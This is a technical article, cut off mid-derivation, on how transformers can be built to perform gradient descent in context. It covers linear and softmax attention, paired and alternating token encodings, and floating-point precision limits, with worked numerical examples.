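# Finite precision, idealized embeddings and scaling assumptions in transformer constructions of in-context gradient descent

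## The basic construction and its assumptions

In-context learning is an improvement in a model's predictions that comes from examples in the prompt, with no change to the network's weights. For example, if a user types three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word alone, a large language model will usually give the French for the fourth. How a network with fixed weights does this is an open question. According to one family of answers, the weights encode a learning algorithm that the network runs on the examples as it processes the prompt.

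The best-studied candidate is gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. Each step measures the error and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Several groups have shown that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can run this method on the examples in its prompt. They show it by construction, writing down an explicit set of weights and checking that a network with those weights computes the algorithm. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest construction. It uses one layer and a few matrices made mostly of zeros and ones, and it can be checked by hand, but it requires conditions that no deployed language model meets.

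### Attention with and without the softmax

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the standard formal description, in which each layer has two parts. An attention sublayer moves information between positions, and a feed-forward sublayer then applies the same small network to every position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already at each position. This running vector is the residual stream, and its length is the model's width.

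Attention works through three matrices. At every position $i$ the layer multiplies the token $e_i$ by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update position $j$, it takes the dot product of the query $q_j$ with every key. That gives one score per position, and the scores determine how much each value counts. A last matrix $P$, the projection, maps the weighted sum of the values back into the residual stream. (Standard attention also divides the scores by the square root of the key length, a constant that the weights can absorb.)

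Softmax attention, the standard kind, turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ into the weights

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(s_m)},$$

which are always positive and add up to one. Scores of 3 and 6, for instance, become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. Linear attention leaves this step out and multiplies the values by the raw scores, so that the weights in the same case are simply 3 and 6:

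$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

A negative score now gives a negative weight, and the weights can sum to any value. This version is convenient for a proof because its formula contains only products and sums of token entries, and the gradient of a squared error also contains only products and sums.

### From a weight update to a label update

The task in the proof is least-squares regression, which means finding the linear function with the smallest total squared error on a set of examples. The prompt holds $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, and then a test input whose label the network has to predict. For a linear model $y = Wx$ the loss is

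$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top.$$

Each example contributes its current error multiplied by its input.

A transformer has no obvious place to put $\Delta W$. Its weights stay fixed while it processes a prompt, and only the token vectors change. Von Oswald and colleagues get round this with one line of algebra. Put the updated weights into the loss and regroup the terms:

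$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert (W + \Delta W)x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) \rVert^2.$$

Changing the model's weights from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$ gives the same error on every example as keeping $W$ and subtracting $\Delta W x_i$ from each label. A network can therefore reproduce the effect of a gradient step without changing its own weights, provided that it can make this subtraction. The labels are stored in the token vectors, which a layer can change.

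### Proposition 1

Suppose that each example arrives as a paired token $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, a single vector that holds both the input and its label. Proposition 1 of the paper states that one head of linear attention (one set of the matrices above) can carry out the label update for all tokens at once. The weights that prove it are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I.$$

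Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices the size of the input and the label, and $W_0$ is the linear model from which gradient descent starts. The value matrix contains $W_0$, so the starting point is part of the network's weights.

The key and query matrices keep a token's input and erase its label, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top x_j$. The value matrix erases the input and writes $W_0 x_i - y_i$ into the label slot, which is the error of the starting model on example $i$. Linear attention multiplies each error by the matching score and adds up the results, and $P$ scales the total by $\eta/N$:

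$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j.$$

The sum is the gradient formula with the opposite sign and an extra factor $x_j$ on the right. The update leaves the inputs unchanged and subtracts exactly $\Delta W x_j$ from each label.

The test input has no label, so its label slot starts at $-W_0 x_{\text{test}}$. The same update turns this into $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, and multiplying by $-1$ gives the updated model's prediction. A final projection matrix, which transformers usually have, can apply the sign change.

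Other weights give the same output, because the formula depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying one product by any nonzero number $s$ and dividing the other by $s$ also leaves the output unchanged.

### The step in numbers

As an example, the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ lie on the line $y = 2x$ and serve as the $N = 2$ examples, with $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The test input is 3, so the true answer is 6.

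The starting model predicts 0 everywhere, so its errors are $-2$ and $-4$. Multiplying each error by its input and adding the results gives $(-2)(1) + (-4)(2) = -10$, so the gradient step is $\Delta W = -(0.1/2)(-10) = 0.5$. The updated model has weight 0.5 and predicts $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for the input 3.

The attention layer reaches the same number by another route. For the test token the scores are $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the values are $-2$ and $-4$. The weighted sum is $-6 - 24 = -30$. Scaled by $0.05$ it is $-1.5$, which lands in the label slot of the test token and becomes 1.5 after the sign change. A second layer with the same weights takes a second step:

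| Token | Label slot at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with input 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| Example with input 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Test input 3 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.625 |
| Prediction for the test input | 0 | 1.5 | 2.625 |

The construction reproduces one gradient step exactly, but its prediction is 1.5 against a true value of 6 because one step at this learning rate is a poor predictor. The step lowers the loss from 5 to 2.8125. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining gap between the prediction and the true value, so sixteen layers bring the prediction to 5.94. With $\eta = 0.4$, a single step would have reached 6. The network's deviation from gradient descent (here, 0) is separate from gradient descent's distance from the right answer (here, 4.5), and a change to the arithmetic or the architecture can affect either one without much effect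 on the other.

### An existence proof, and what training adds

Proposition 1 is a claim about expressive power. It states that at least one setting of the weights in a single linear-attention layer computes a gradient step exactly for every prompt of $N$ paired tokens. The claim is deterministic and does not cover training. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in the introduction to *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that real weights come from non-convex optimization over many random problems, and that the existence of a good setting does not show that the optimization reaches it. Good performance does not show this either, since two different algorithms can give nearly the same predictions on the tested prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues question whether training finds the construction that Akyürek and colleagues published in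 parallel, which uses several layers for one gradient step. They report that small networks trained on regression do come close to their own, simpler weights.

Later theory supports them for a single linear-attention layer. Ahn and colleagues, and independently Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that on regression problems whose inputs and true weights follow a standard Gaussian distribution, such a layer minimizes its average error by taking one gradient step from zero. When the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, in which a fixed matrix rescales the gradient to compensate.

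Ahn and colleagues derive a formula that, for noiseless data, gives a best learning rate of $N/(N + d + 1)$, where $d$ is the length of the input. With two examples in one dimension, this rate is 0.5. On the prompt above it would overshoot to 7.5, because it is the best rate on average over random prompts, not for this one. Mahankali and colleagues also describe a result about training by Zhang and colleagues, which is that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings a one-layer linear transformer to this optimum.

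A gradient step is "optimal" here only in the sense that one linear-attention layer can't do better. The best predictor for noisy data of this kind is ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression requires a matrix inverse, which one such layer can't compute.

### What the proof takes for granted

Some of the conditions behind Proposition 1 are in its statement, and others are only in the notation.

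- Numbers are exact reals. Products and sums carry no error, however many of them the network chains together. Kolaitis and Sengupta, by contrast, treat the number of bits as a resource of the transformer, like depth or width, and often let it grow with the logarithm of the input length.

- Each token holds an input and its label together. Ordinary text does not come like this: a question and its answer occupy different positions. Mahankali and colleagues keep the pairing because it simplifies the analysis. With separate tokens they would have to deal with scores between one label and another, and between labels and inputs.

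- Attention has no softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues introduce this as their only departure from the standard model (the treatment of the query, below, is arguably another). It is less artificial than it was in 2023, since some large language models now contain relatives of linear attention. Of the 27 attention-type layers in Kimi Linear, 20 are of this sort, and Qwen3.5 has three for every softmax layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). But those layers use more complicated update rules than the plain sum in the proof. Their designers also kept some softmax layers, and *Delta-Matching* (2026) gives weaknesses in retrieval and in in-context learning as the reason for mixing the two kinds.

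- There is no layer normalization, the operation that shifts and rescales each position's vector to mean zero and unit variance. Real transformers apply it throughout. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out of their formal model too, with the warning that it can change what a transformer is able to compute "drastically", depending on how one models it.

- The test token supplies a query but no key and no value. When $W_0 = 0$ this makes no difference in the first layer, because the test token's label slot holds 0 and so does its value. Von Oswald and colleagues remark that one can then drop the exclusion. With more layers that stops being true. After one layer of the worked example the slot holds $-1.5$, and if the test token now joins the sum, it acts as a third example with input 3 and label 0. The second layer then predicts 1.95 instead of 2.625, and further layers settle at about 2.14, which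 is what least squares gives for three points of which one is wrong.

- The weights contain the factor $1/N$, so they suit prompts of one length. Ahn and colleagues put the factor into the architecture instead and call it a matter of notation, which is fair as long as $N$ is fixed. Suppose, though, that the layer above, with its built-in $0.1/2 = 0.05$, receives each of the two examples twice. The sum doubles and the prediction becomes 3, although the data contain nothing new. With eight copies of each it is 12, as far above the true value as the starting guess of 0 was below it, and on longer prompts of this kind every extra layer makes the error larger.

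- Each gradient step uses up one layer. Stacking $K$ copies of the layer gives $K$ steps, with the labels in the residual stream carrying the progress from one to the next, and a network of fixed depth can't take more steps on a harder problem.

The construction also has no feed-forward sublayers. This simplification is harmless because a feed-forward sublayer with all its weights set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream.

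### Floating-point formats

Computers store a floating-point number in a fixed number of bits: one for the sign, some for an exponent that sets the scale, and the rest for a significand that holds the leading digits. *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026) gives the rule that error analysis relies on: one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division returns the exact result times $(1 + \delta)$, with $|\delta| \le u$, as long as nothing leaves the format's range. The constant $u$, called the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error that rounding to the format can cause. *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (Cui and Liu, 2026) defines it as $2^{-p}$ for a significand of $p$ bits. The table takes its bit counts and ranges from *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018). Its significand counts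 include the leading bit, which is always 1 for normal numbers and is not stored by the hardware.

| Format | Significand bits | Exponent bits | Unit roundoff $u$ | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 8 | $2^{-24} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| float16 | 11 | 5 | $2^{-11} \approx 4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.55 \times 10^{4}$ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | $2^{-8} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |

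Google designed bfloat16 for neural networks. It has the range of float32 but only about three decimal digits of precision. For example, Higham (2020), in *what is bfloat16 arithmetic*, lists 65280, 65536 and 66048 as consecutive values. The format also cannot exactly represent the projection weight of 0.05 in the small example above. The nearest bfloat16 number is 0.050048828125, about 0.1% too large. Multiplying it by the weighted sum of $-30$ gives $-1.50146$, which rounds to $-1.5$ in bfloat16, so the prediction is unchanged in this case.

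Long sums are more sensitive to rounding. Higham illustrates this with the series $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic but stops growing in floating point once the next term is too small to change the rounded total. A reader of his post found that in bfloat16 this happens after 65 terms, at 5.0625. The attention sum over $N$ examples could stop growing in the same way if the hardware kept the running total in bfloat16, but often it doesn't. For example, the Intel matrix units that Cui and Liu use multiply bfloat16 numbers and add the products in float32.

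A number format's range can matter as well as its precision. In exact arithmetic, $PW_V$ can be multiplied by any nonzero $s$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ divided by $s$ without changing the output, but float16 limits the choice of $s$ because no matrix entry can exceed about 65,500 in magnitude.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, treat float32 and bfloat16 as the baseline for training and cite DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that 8-bit formats work at the largest scale. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model with most of its matrix products in a simulated 4-bit format, and its final validation loss was 0.007 above that of the bfloat16 run. The optimizer kept a full-precision copy of the weights. A bound that holds for bfloat16, with $u = 2^{-8}$, therefore covers common practice but not the lowest precision in use.

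## Hand-designed input encodings

Proposition 1 takes paired tokens as input. Ordinary text does not contain them, so an earlier layer of a real model would have to build them.

### Why a label has to share a vector with its input

Starting from $W_0 = 0$, a gradient step needs the sum $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, in which each label multiplies its own input. It is easier to see where an attention layer can find this sum after rewriting linear attention as one matrix product:

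$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\,W_V\,M\,W_K^\top W_Q\,e_j, \qquad M = \sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

Everything that the layer takes from the examples passes through $M$. With paired tokens $(x_i, y_i)$, and with separate tokens $(x_i, 0)$ and $(0, y_i)$, this matrix is

$$M_{\text{paired}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum x_i x_i^\top & \sum x_i y_i^\top \\ \sum y_i x_i^\top & \sum y_i y_i^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sum x_i x_i^\top & 0 \\ 0 & \sum y_i y_i^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

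The lower left block of the paired matrix is the sum required for gradient descent. In the separate case, this block is zero, and no choice of weights can recover the sum.

In the earlier example, one step on $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ predicted 1.5 for the input 3. If the labels are swapped, giving $(1, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$, the step should predict 1.2. If both original labels change sign, it should predict $-1.5$. But with separate tokens, $M$ has the entries 5 and 20 on its diagonal in all three cases, so the layer gives the same output each time.

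Extra entries that record each token's position don't solve this within one layer. They add label-position and input-position products to $M$, but the layer can't multiply the two kinds together because its output is linear in $M$. A second layer can, so separate tokens require at least one additional layer to bring $x_i$ and $y_i$ together.

The construction requires $x$ and $y$ to be paired in one token, but their places within the vector matter much less and are fixed in the proof for notational convenience. Suppose a learned embedding replaces every token $e$ by $Ee$, where the columns of $E$ are linearly independent. Then $E$ has a left inverse $E^+$. Replacing $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ with $W_K E^+$, $W_Q E^+$ and $W_V E^+$, and $P$ with $EP$, gives exactly the same update in the new coordinates.

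### The formats in the literature

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) puts inputs and labels in separate, alternating tokens. An input becomes $(0, x_i)$ and a label becomes $(y_i, 0, \dots, 0)$, both of length $d + 1$. An embedding layer appends zeros to every token as scratch space for later results.

Their network first copies $x_1$ into the column of $y_1$. It then computes the current prediction $w^\top x_1$, subtracts $y_1$, multiplies the error by $x_1$, forms the new weights $w'$, moves them to the next column and multiplies them by the next input. The full chain takes nine operations, at one layer each, to process one example. A pass over $n$ examples therefore takes a number of layers proportional to $n$, whereas the construction in Proposition 1 processes all the examples in one layer.

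To control the copying, Akyürek and colleagues add a position vector to each token that contains the keys and queries the token will need at each layer. The key and query matrices only have to read out the right entries. If position $i$ should attend to the position before it, its key is the one-hot vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ (all zeros except for a one in place $i$) and its query is $N\mathbf{e}_{i-1}$, where $N$ here is a sufficiently large number. Attention to one fixed token needs only a single entry for the key and one for the query. Positions before the fixed token have nothing to attend to, so the proof assumes that their softmax includes an extra, imaginary position with a score of zero. The position vectors therefore contain even the last layer's attention pattern before the first layer runs.

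Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, return to paired tokens and append a block of zeros, a constant 1, and an indicator that is 1 for the examples and 0 for the test token. One of their constructions replaces the zeros with the estimated weight vector $\hat{w}$, whereas the construction in Proposition 1 does not store the weights and keeps its progress in the labels. The constant minus the indicator is 1 only for the test token, so an attention head can subtract a large multiple of this difference to make that token's score negative. Their attention uses a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, so the head ignores the test token. Von Oswald and colleagues excluded it by changing the attention sum.

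*How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences of vectors that follow $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, with a new matrix $W$ for every sequence, instead of separate inputs and labels. The network has to predict the next vector, so each vector is both the label for the one before it and the input for the one after it. The tokens are $e_t = (0, s_t, s_{t-1})$, so each holds the current vector and the previous one in separate blocks. This format is closer to language, where the same word can be an input in one place and a label in another, and only the order distinguishes the two roles.

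| Format | Contents of one token | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Paired (Proposition 1) | Input and label | $d + 1$ |
| Alternating (Proposition 3, below) | Input or label, with a one-hot position | $4N + 2$ |
| Separate, with stored keys and queries | Input or label, scratch space, attention pattern of every layer | Order of $n + d$ in the reference code |
| Paired, with constant and indicator | Input, label, zeros, 1, example or test | A constant multiple of $d$ |
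| With predecessor | Zeros, current vector, previous vector | $3d$ |

Sander and colleagues criticize these assumptions most strongly. They point out that nothing guarantees that a trained transformer will concatenate its tokens in the first layer. They prove that softmax attention with two heads can form their augmented tokens to any accuracy, but they still call relying on earlier layers for this a strong assumption.

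### Proposition 3: copying a label into the preceding token

von Oswald and colleagues try to remove the assumption with a layer that builds paired tokens out of alternating ones. The prompt is now $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ and ends with the test input, which makes $2N + 1$ tokens. Each has two halves of length $2N + 1$. The upper half $z_j$ holds an input or a label, filled up with zeros, and the lower half holds the one-hot position $p_j$.

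Let $S$ be the matrix that shifts a position by one, $S p_j = p_{j+1}$. The weights are

$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & S \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & -S^\top \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = I.$$

(The paper prints the same shift matrix in $W_Q$ and $W_V$, but the value matrix needs the transpose, which shifts back.)

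The key of position $i$ is $p_i$ and the query of position $j$ is $p_{j+1}$. Their dot product is 1 for the next token and 0 for every other token, so linear attention returns the value of the next token and nothing else. In the lower half this value is $z_{j+1} - p_j$. Adding it cancels the old position code and leaves the content of the next token:

$$(z_j,\; p_j) \;\leftarrow\; (z_j,\; z_{j+1}).$$

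A token that held $x_1$ now holds $x_1$ and $y_1$, as Proposition 1 requires.

The label tokens also copy their neighbours, which creates unwanted pairs such as $y_1$ with $x_2$. Von Oswald and colleagues see this as desirable for language, where any two adjacent tokens might count as an example. For regression, they suggest clearing these tokens with a two-head layer, although the proposition itself is stated for one head. The construction also copies each label backwards to the input before it. A language model that can only attend to earlier positions can't do that, and would have to copy the input forward to the label, as the network of Akyürek and colleagues does.

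### The score that softmax needs

Proposition 3 covers both linear and softmax attention. According to the appendix, the score vector is one-hot and stays one-hot under the softmax. This is incorrect for the weights as given, and a short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how large the error is.

Most of the paper's experiments use $N = 10$ examples, which would make 21 tokens in this format. The next token has a score of 1 and the other twenty have a score of 0, so its softmax weight is

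$$\frac{e}{e + 20} \approx 0.12.$$

The other tokens get 0.044 each, or 0.88 in total. The copied label is therefore scaled down to 12% of its size and mixed with the nine other labels. If the labels are independent, with mean zero and equal spread, the nine other labels add noise with a standard deviation of $0.044 \times \sqrt{9} \approx 0.13$ times that of a label, slightly larger than the signal. The usual division of scores by the square root of the key length, here $\sqrt{42}$, would lower the copied label's weight to 0.055, compared with 0.048 under uniform attention.

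Multiplying $W_Q$ by a large enough number $s$ fixes this by raising the next token's score to $s$ while leaving the others at zero. With $T$ tokens, the next token's weight is $e^s/(e^s + T - 1)$, so a weight of 0.999 requires $s = \ln 999 + \ln(T - 1)$.

| Examples in the prompt | Tokens | Weight at a score of 1 | Score for a weight of 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.12 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.013 | 12.2 |
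| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.0014 | 14.5 |

The required score grows only logarithmically with the length, and 14.5 is not extreme. At a weight of 0.999, the copied label is off by roughly 0.1%, less than the 0.4% error that rounding to bfloat16 can cause. The claim in the appendix therefore holds approximately after a small change to the weights, the same change that Akyürek and colleagues make with their large $N$. The test token is an exception because it has no next token. Its query is therefore zero, so softmax attention returns the average of all the values, whereas linear attention returns zero.

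A second head would make the copy exact at a score of 1. The unwanted part of the first head's output is 0.044 times the sum of all values, which is the same for every token that has a successor. If all its scores are zero, the second head returns the average of the values, which can be scaled to cancel this unwanted part. With 21 tokens, 13.2 times the first head's output minus 12.2 times the second's gives the next token's value. However, these factors work only for prompts of that length, and they multiply each head's rounding error by about 12 or 13.

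One-hot positions need one entry per token, and sharper attention doesn't change this. At 1,000 examples the tokens of Proposition 3 would have 4,002 entries, whatever the dimension of the data. The proof could use a shorter code instead. Five entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$ are enough to encode 21 positions. A token that stores its own code as a key and the next position's code as a query gets a score of 5 with the next token and at most 3 with any other. Multiplying the scores by 4.3 brings the weight on the next token to 0.999. A code for 2,001 positions would need only eleven entries.

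Trained networks don't seem to need one-hot codes either. Akyürek and colleagues varied the width of transformers that received each pair as two separate tokens. Predictions came close to those of ridge regression once the width reached 16 for eight-dimensional inputs and 32 for sixteen-dimensional ones. The prompts had 40 pairs, or 80 tokens, so neither width could hold a one-hot code for every position.

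### What training on alternating tokens produced

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a network with two attention layers on alternating tokens to see whether it would learn the copying by itself. Two layers can take two gradient steps on paired tokens, but on alternating tokens the loss fell only to that of one step. Training also took about ten times as long, and its speed varied widely across random seeds.

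To find out what the first layer was doing, they measured how strongly its output at each position depended on each input token. Shortly before the loss fell to the level of gradient descent, the output became sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the rest. They interpret this as the first layer merging input and label, which leaves one layer for one gradient step. This interpretation explains the missing step well, but the evidence for it consists of a loss value and a sensitivity measure. That is weaker than the evidence for paired tokens, where they compared the trained weights of a single layer directly with the construction. They call these findings preliminary.

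The network learned to copy only with softmax attention in the first layer. Attempts to train it with linear attention in both layers failed. The proof would suggest the opposite, since with the weights of Proposition 3, linear attention copies exactly and softmax attention fails. The paper relates this result to earlier work by Olsson and colleagues, in which softmax attention learned to copy easily.

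The trained networks of Akyürek and colleagues give some further support. On four-dimensional problems, they trained a probe, a small model used to read a given quantity from the hidden states. When $n$ was small, the probe found the least-squares weights for the first $n$ examples mainly at the position of $y_n$. In a network that attends only to earlier tokens, this is the first position where both $x_n$ and $y_n$ are available. The result is consistent with a copying step, but it does not show that the next step is gradient descent rather than another method.

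### When the tokens stay as they are

Sander and colleagues also worked out what a single layer does when the tokens are $e_t = s_t$, without the predecessor. They restrict $W$ to diagonal matrices whose diagonal entries are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so each coordinate of the sequence rotates by a fixed angle at every step.

With augmented tokens, the best linear-attention layer of the restricted form studied takes one gradient step from $W = 0$. Its step size approaches $3/(2T_{\max})$, where $T_{\max}$ is the length of the longest sequence. In a single coordinate, this step rotates the last vector by the correct angle but gets its length wrong by a factor of about 1.5 for the longest sequences.

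With plain tokens, the best layer instead multiplies the last vector, entry by entry, by the complex conjugate of the one before, which gives the rotation exactly. It then applies that rotation to the last vector. If a coordinate goes from $1$ to $i$, the product is $i$ and the prediction is $-1$. The prediction has zero error and uses only the last two vectors. One layer is enough, despite the argument about $M$ above, because the query token is also half of the last pair, whereas in regression the query comes from a test input that belongs to no example.

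So the input format can determine whether gradient descent is the best a layer can do. The result requires at least as many heads as dimensions, and the query comes from the second-to-last token, which the paper acknowledges is not standard practice. It also assumes noise-free data. With noisy data, a rule that recovers $W$ from a single pair would lose much of its advantage.

### Labels that are words

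In regression, a prediction can be subtracted from the label because both are numbers. *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data* (Wang, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) works out what the gradient step becomes for text, where the label is an item from a vocabulary.

Each of the $C$ possible labels has a learned embedding vector $w_c$. A hidden function $f$ maps an input to a vector, and the probability of label $c$ is the softmax of the dot products $w_c^\top f(x)$. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Gradient descent on this loss changes the value of $f$ at each input $x_j$ by

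$$\Delta f(x_j) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,w_{y_i} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x_i)\,w_c\Big]\,\kappa(x_i, x_j),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and the kernel $\kappa$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The authors call this functional gradient descent, since the network updates the values of $f$ and never writes down its parameters. The formula has the same shape as Proposition 1: an error for each example, times a similarity score that attention can supply. The error is now the embedding of the correct label minus the average embedding under the current prediction.

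For example, suppose there are two words with embeddings $1$ and $-1$, a single example labelled with the first word, and $\kappa = \alpha = 1$. At $f = 0$, both words have probability 0.5, the average embedding is 0 and the error is 1. After one step, $f = 1$, the first word has probability 0.88, the average embedding is 0.76 and the error falls to 0.24.

This average is the difficult part because it is not linear in $f$ and the network has to recompute it for every example at every step. However, it has exactly the form of softmax attention with $f(x_i)$ as the query and the vocabulary embeddings as both keys and values. Wang and colleagues therefore propose an architecture that follows each self-attention layer with a cross-attention layer, which attends to a second set of vectors. This architecture carries out several steps exactly. A standard language model compares its state with the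 whole vocabulary only at the output, so its feed-forward sublayers would have to approximate the average between layers.

Discrete labels can therefore be handled in principle, and learned embeddings follow from the derivation rather than being an extra assumption. The link to ordinary transformers is weaker. The derivation needs a symmetric kernel, and the softmax attention kernel is generally not symmetric. The paper extends the theory to softmax and shows that the gradient-descent solution is a stationary point of training, where the training gradient is zero, but this does not imply that training reaches it. Wang and colleagues also trained their architecture on children's stories and report that it produced text of similar quality to a comparable transformer's, with far fewer parameters. This shows that the design is workable, but not that a transformer without the extra layers computes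 the same thing. Each example is also still given as one input vector with one label.

### Examples that span many tokens

Sander and colleagues made one direct test on learned embeddings. They took about 325,000 tokens of *Moby-Dick*, looked up each token's GPT-2 embedding, and cut the text into sequences of five tokens. For every sequence they solved for a matrix $W$ with $s_{t+1} = W s_t$, then repeated this after shuffling all the tokens. Sequences with a fitting error above a tiny threshold were four times as common in the shuffled text.

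They take this as support for their model of the data, but the support is weak because the vectors have 1,280 entries and each sequence has only four transitions, so a matrix that fits perfectly nearly always exists. They explain that the failures come from sequences in which the same token occurs twice with different neighbours. The test therefore mostly measures how often this happens, and gives little evidence about whether a linear rule learned from one part of a text would predict the next part.

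A bigger difficulty is that an example in a real prompt is rarely two adjacent tokens. In a list of film reviews, each followed by a colon and the word "good" or "bad", a head that copies the preceding token into the label would pair "good" with the colon. The network first has to combine the words of the review into one vector at one position, then copy that vector to the label over a distance that varies between reviews. The simplest way to combine them, averaging the word embeddings, loses word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Von Oswald and colleagues remark that the tokens of a pair need not be neighbours, again citing Olsson and colleagues, but their own weights copy across a distance of exactly one.

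If earlier layers do manage to produce a vector for each input, the gradient step carries over. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues covers the simplest case, in which a feed-forward network turns each input $x_i$ into a representation $m(x_i)$. The attention layer then takes its step on the loss

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W m(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2,$$

which is linear regression on the representation in place of the raw input. They tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, ten points to a prompt. A learned linear map embedded each point in 40 dimensions, a feed-forward network with 160 hidden units followed, and then came one layer of self-attention. After training, its predictions were very close to those of a second network of the same design in which an explicit gradient step on the output weights replaced the attention layer. The representation in this experiment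 was learned, but each token still held a point's input and its label from the start, and a feed-forward network works on one position at a time, so it could not have brought them together.

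## Replacing linear attention with softmax, causal masking and layer normalization

Proposition 1 needs linear attention even when the tokens are paired. Most language models use softmax attention, let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and normalize the vectors between sublayers. All three alter the sum that the layer computes.

### A softmax head returns an average

In the running example, with the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and the test input 3, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.047 and 0.953. If the values are the labels, a single head returns $0.047 \times 2 + 0.953 \times 4 \approx 3.9$. Linear attention gives a sum of 30, which the projection scales down to the gradient-descent prediction of 1.5.

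The softmax result happens to be closer to the true value of 6, but it is a weighted average of the labels, so it always lies between 2 and 4. For the test input $-3$, the scores are $-3$ and $-6$ and the head returns 2.1, while the gradient step predicts $-1.5$ and the true value is $-6$. The projection can multiply the average by a constant, but no constant makes the result positive for 3 and negative for $-3$.

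Extra heads help with the sign, but softmax attention can still only approximate the gradient step, and only for inputs of limited size. Each head outputs an average of values, so its output grows at most in proportion to the size of the tokens, whereas the gradient step multiplies a label by two inputs. For the same reason, one softmax layer cannot square a number exactly.

### Subtracting a second head

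The repair that von Oswald and colleagues propose relies on the fact that the exponential is nearly linear for small arguments. If the key and query matrices shrink every score $s_i$ by a small factor $\varepsilon$, then $\exp(\varepsilon s_i) \approx 1 + \varepsilon s_i$. The unwanted part is now the 1, which is the same for every example. A second head with the opposite sign has the terms $1 - \varepsilon s_i$, and subtracting it leaves

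$$(1 + \varepsilon s_i) - (1 - \varepsilon s_i) = 2\varepsilon s_i.$$

This recovers the raw score, up to a constant that the projection can absorb. Only the difference between the two heads' key-query products matters, so the heads don't have to be exact opposites.

The derivation covers the numerators of the softmax. For the denominators, von Oswald and colleagues assume that the projection and value matrices absorb them. But the denominators depend on the examples and on the test input, while the matrices are fixed. Keeping the denominators gives each example the weight

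$$\frac{\exp(\pm\varepsilon s_i)}{\sum_m \exp(\pm\varepsilon s_m)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\big(1 \pm \varepsilon (s_i - \bar{s})\big),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean score. The difference between the two heads is then

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(s_i - \bar{s}),$$

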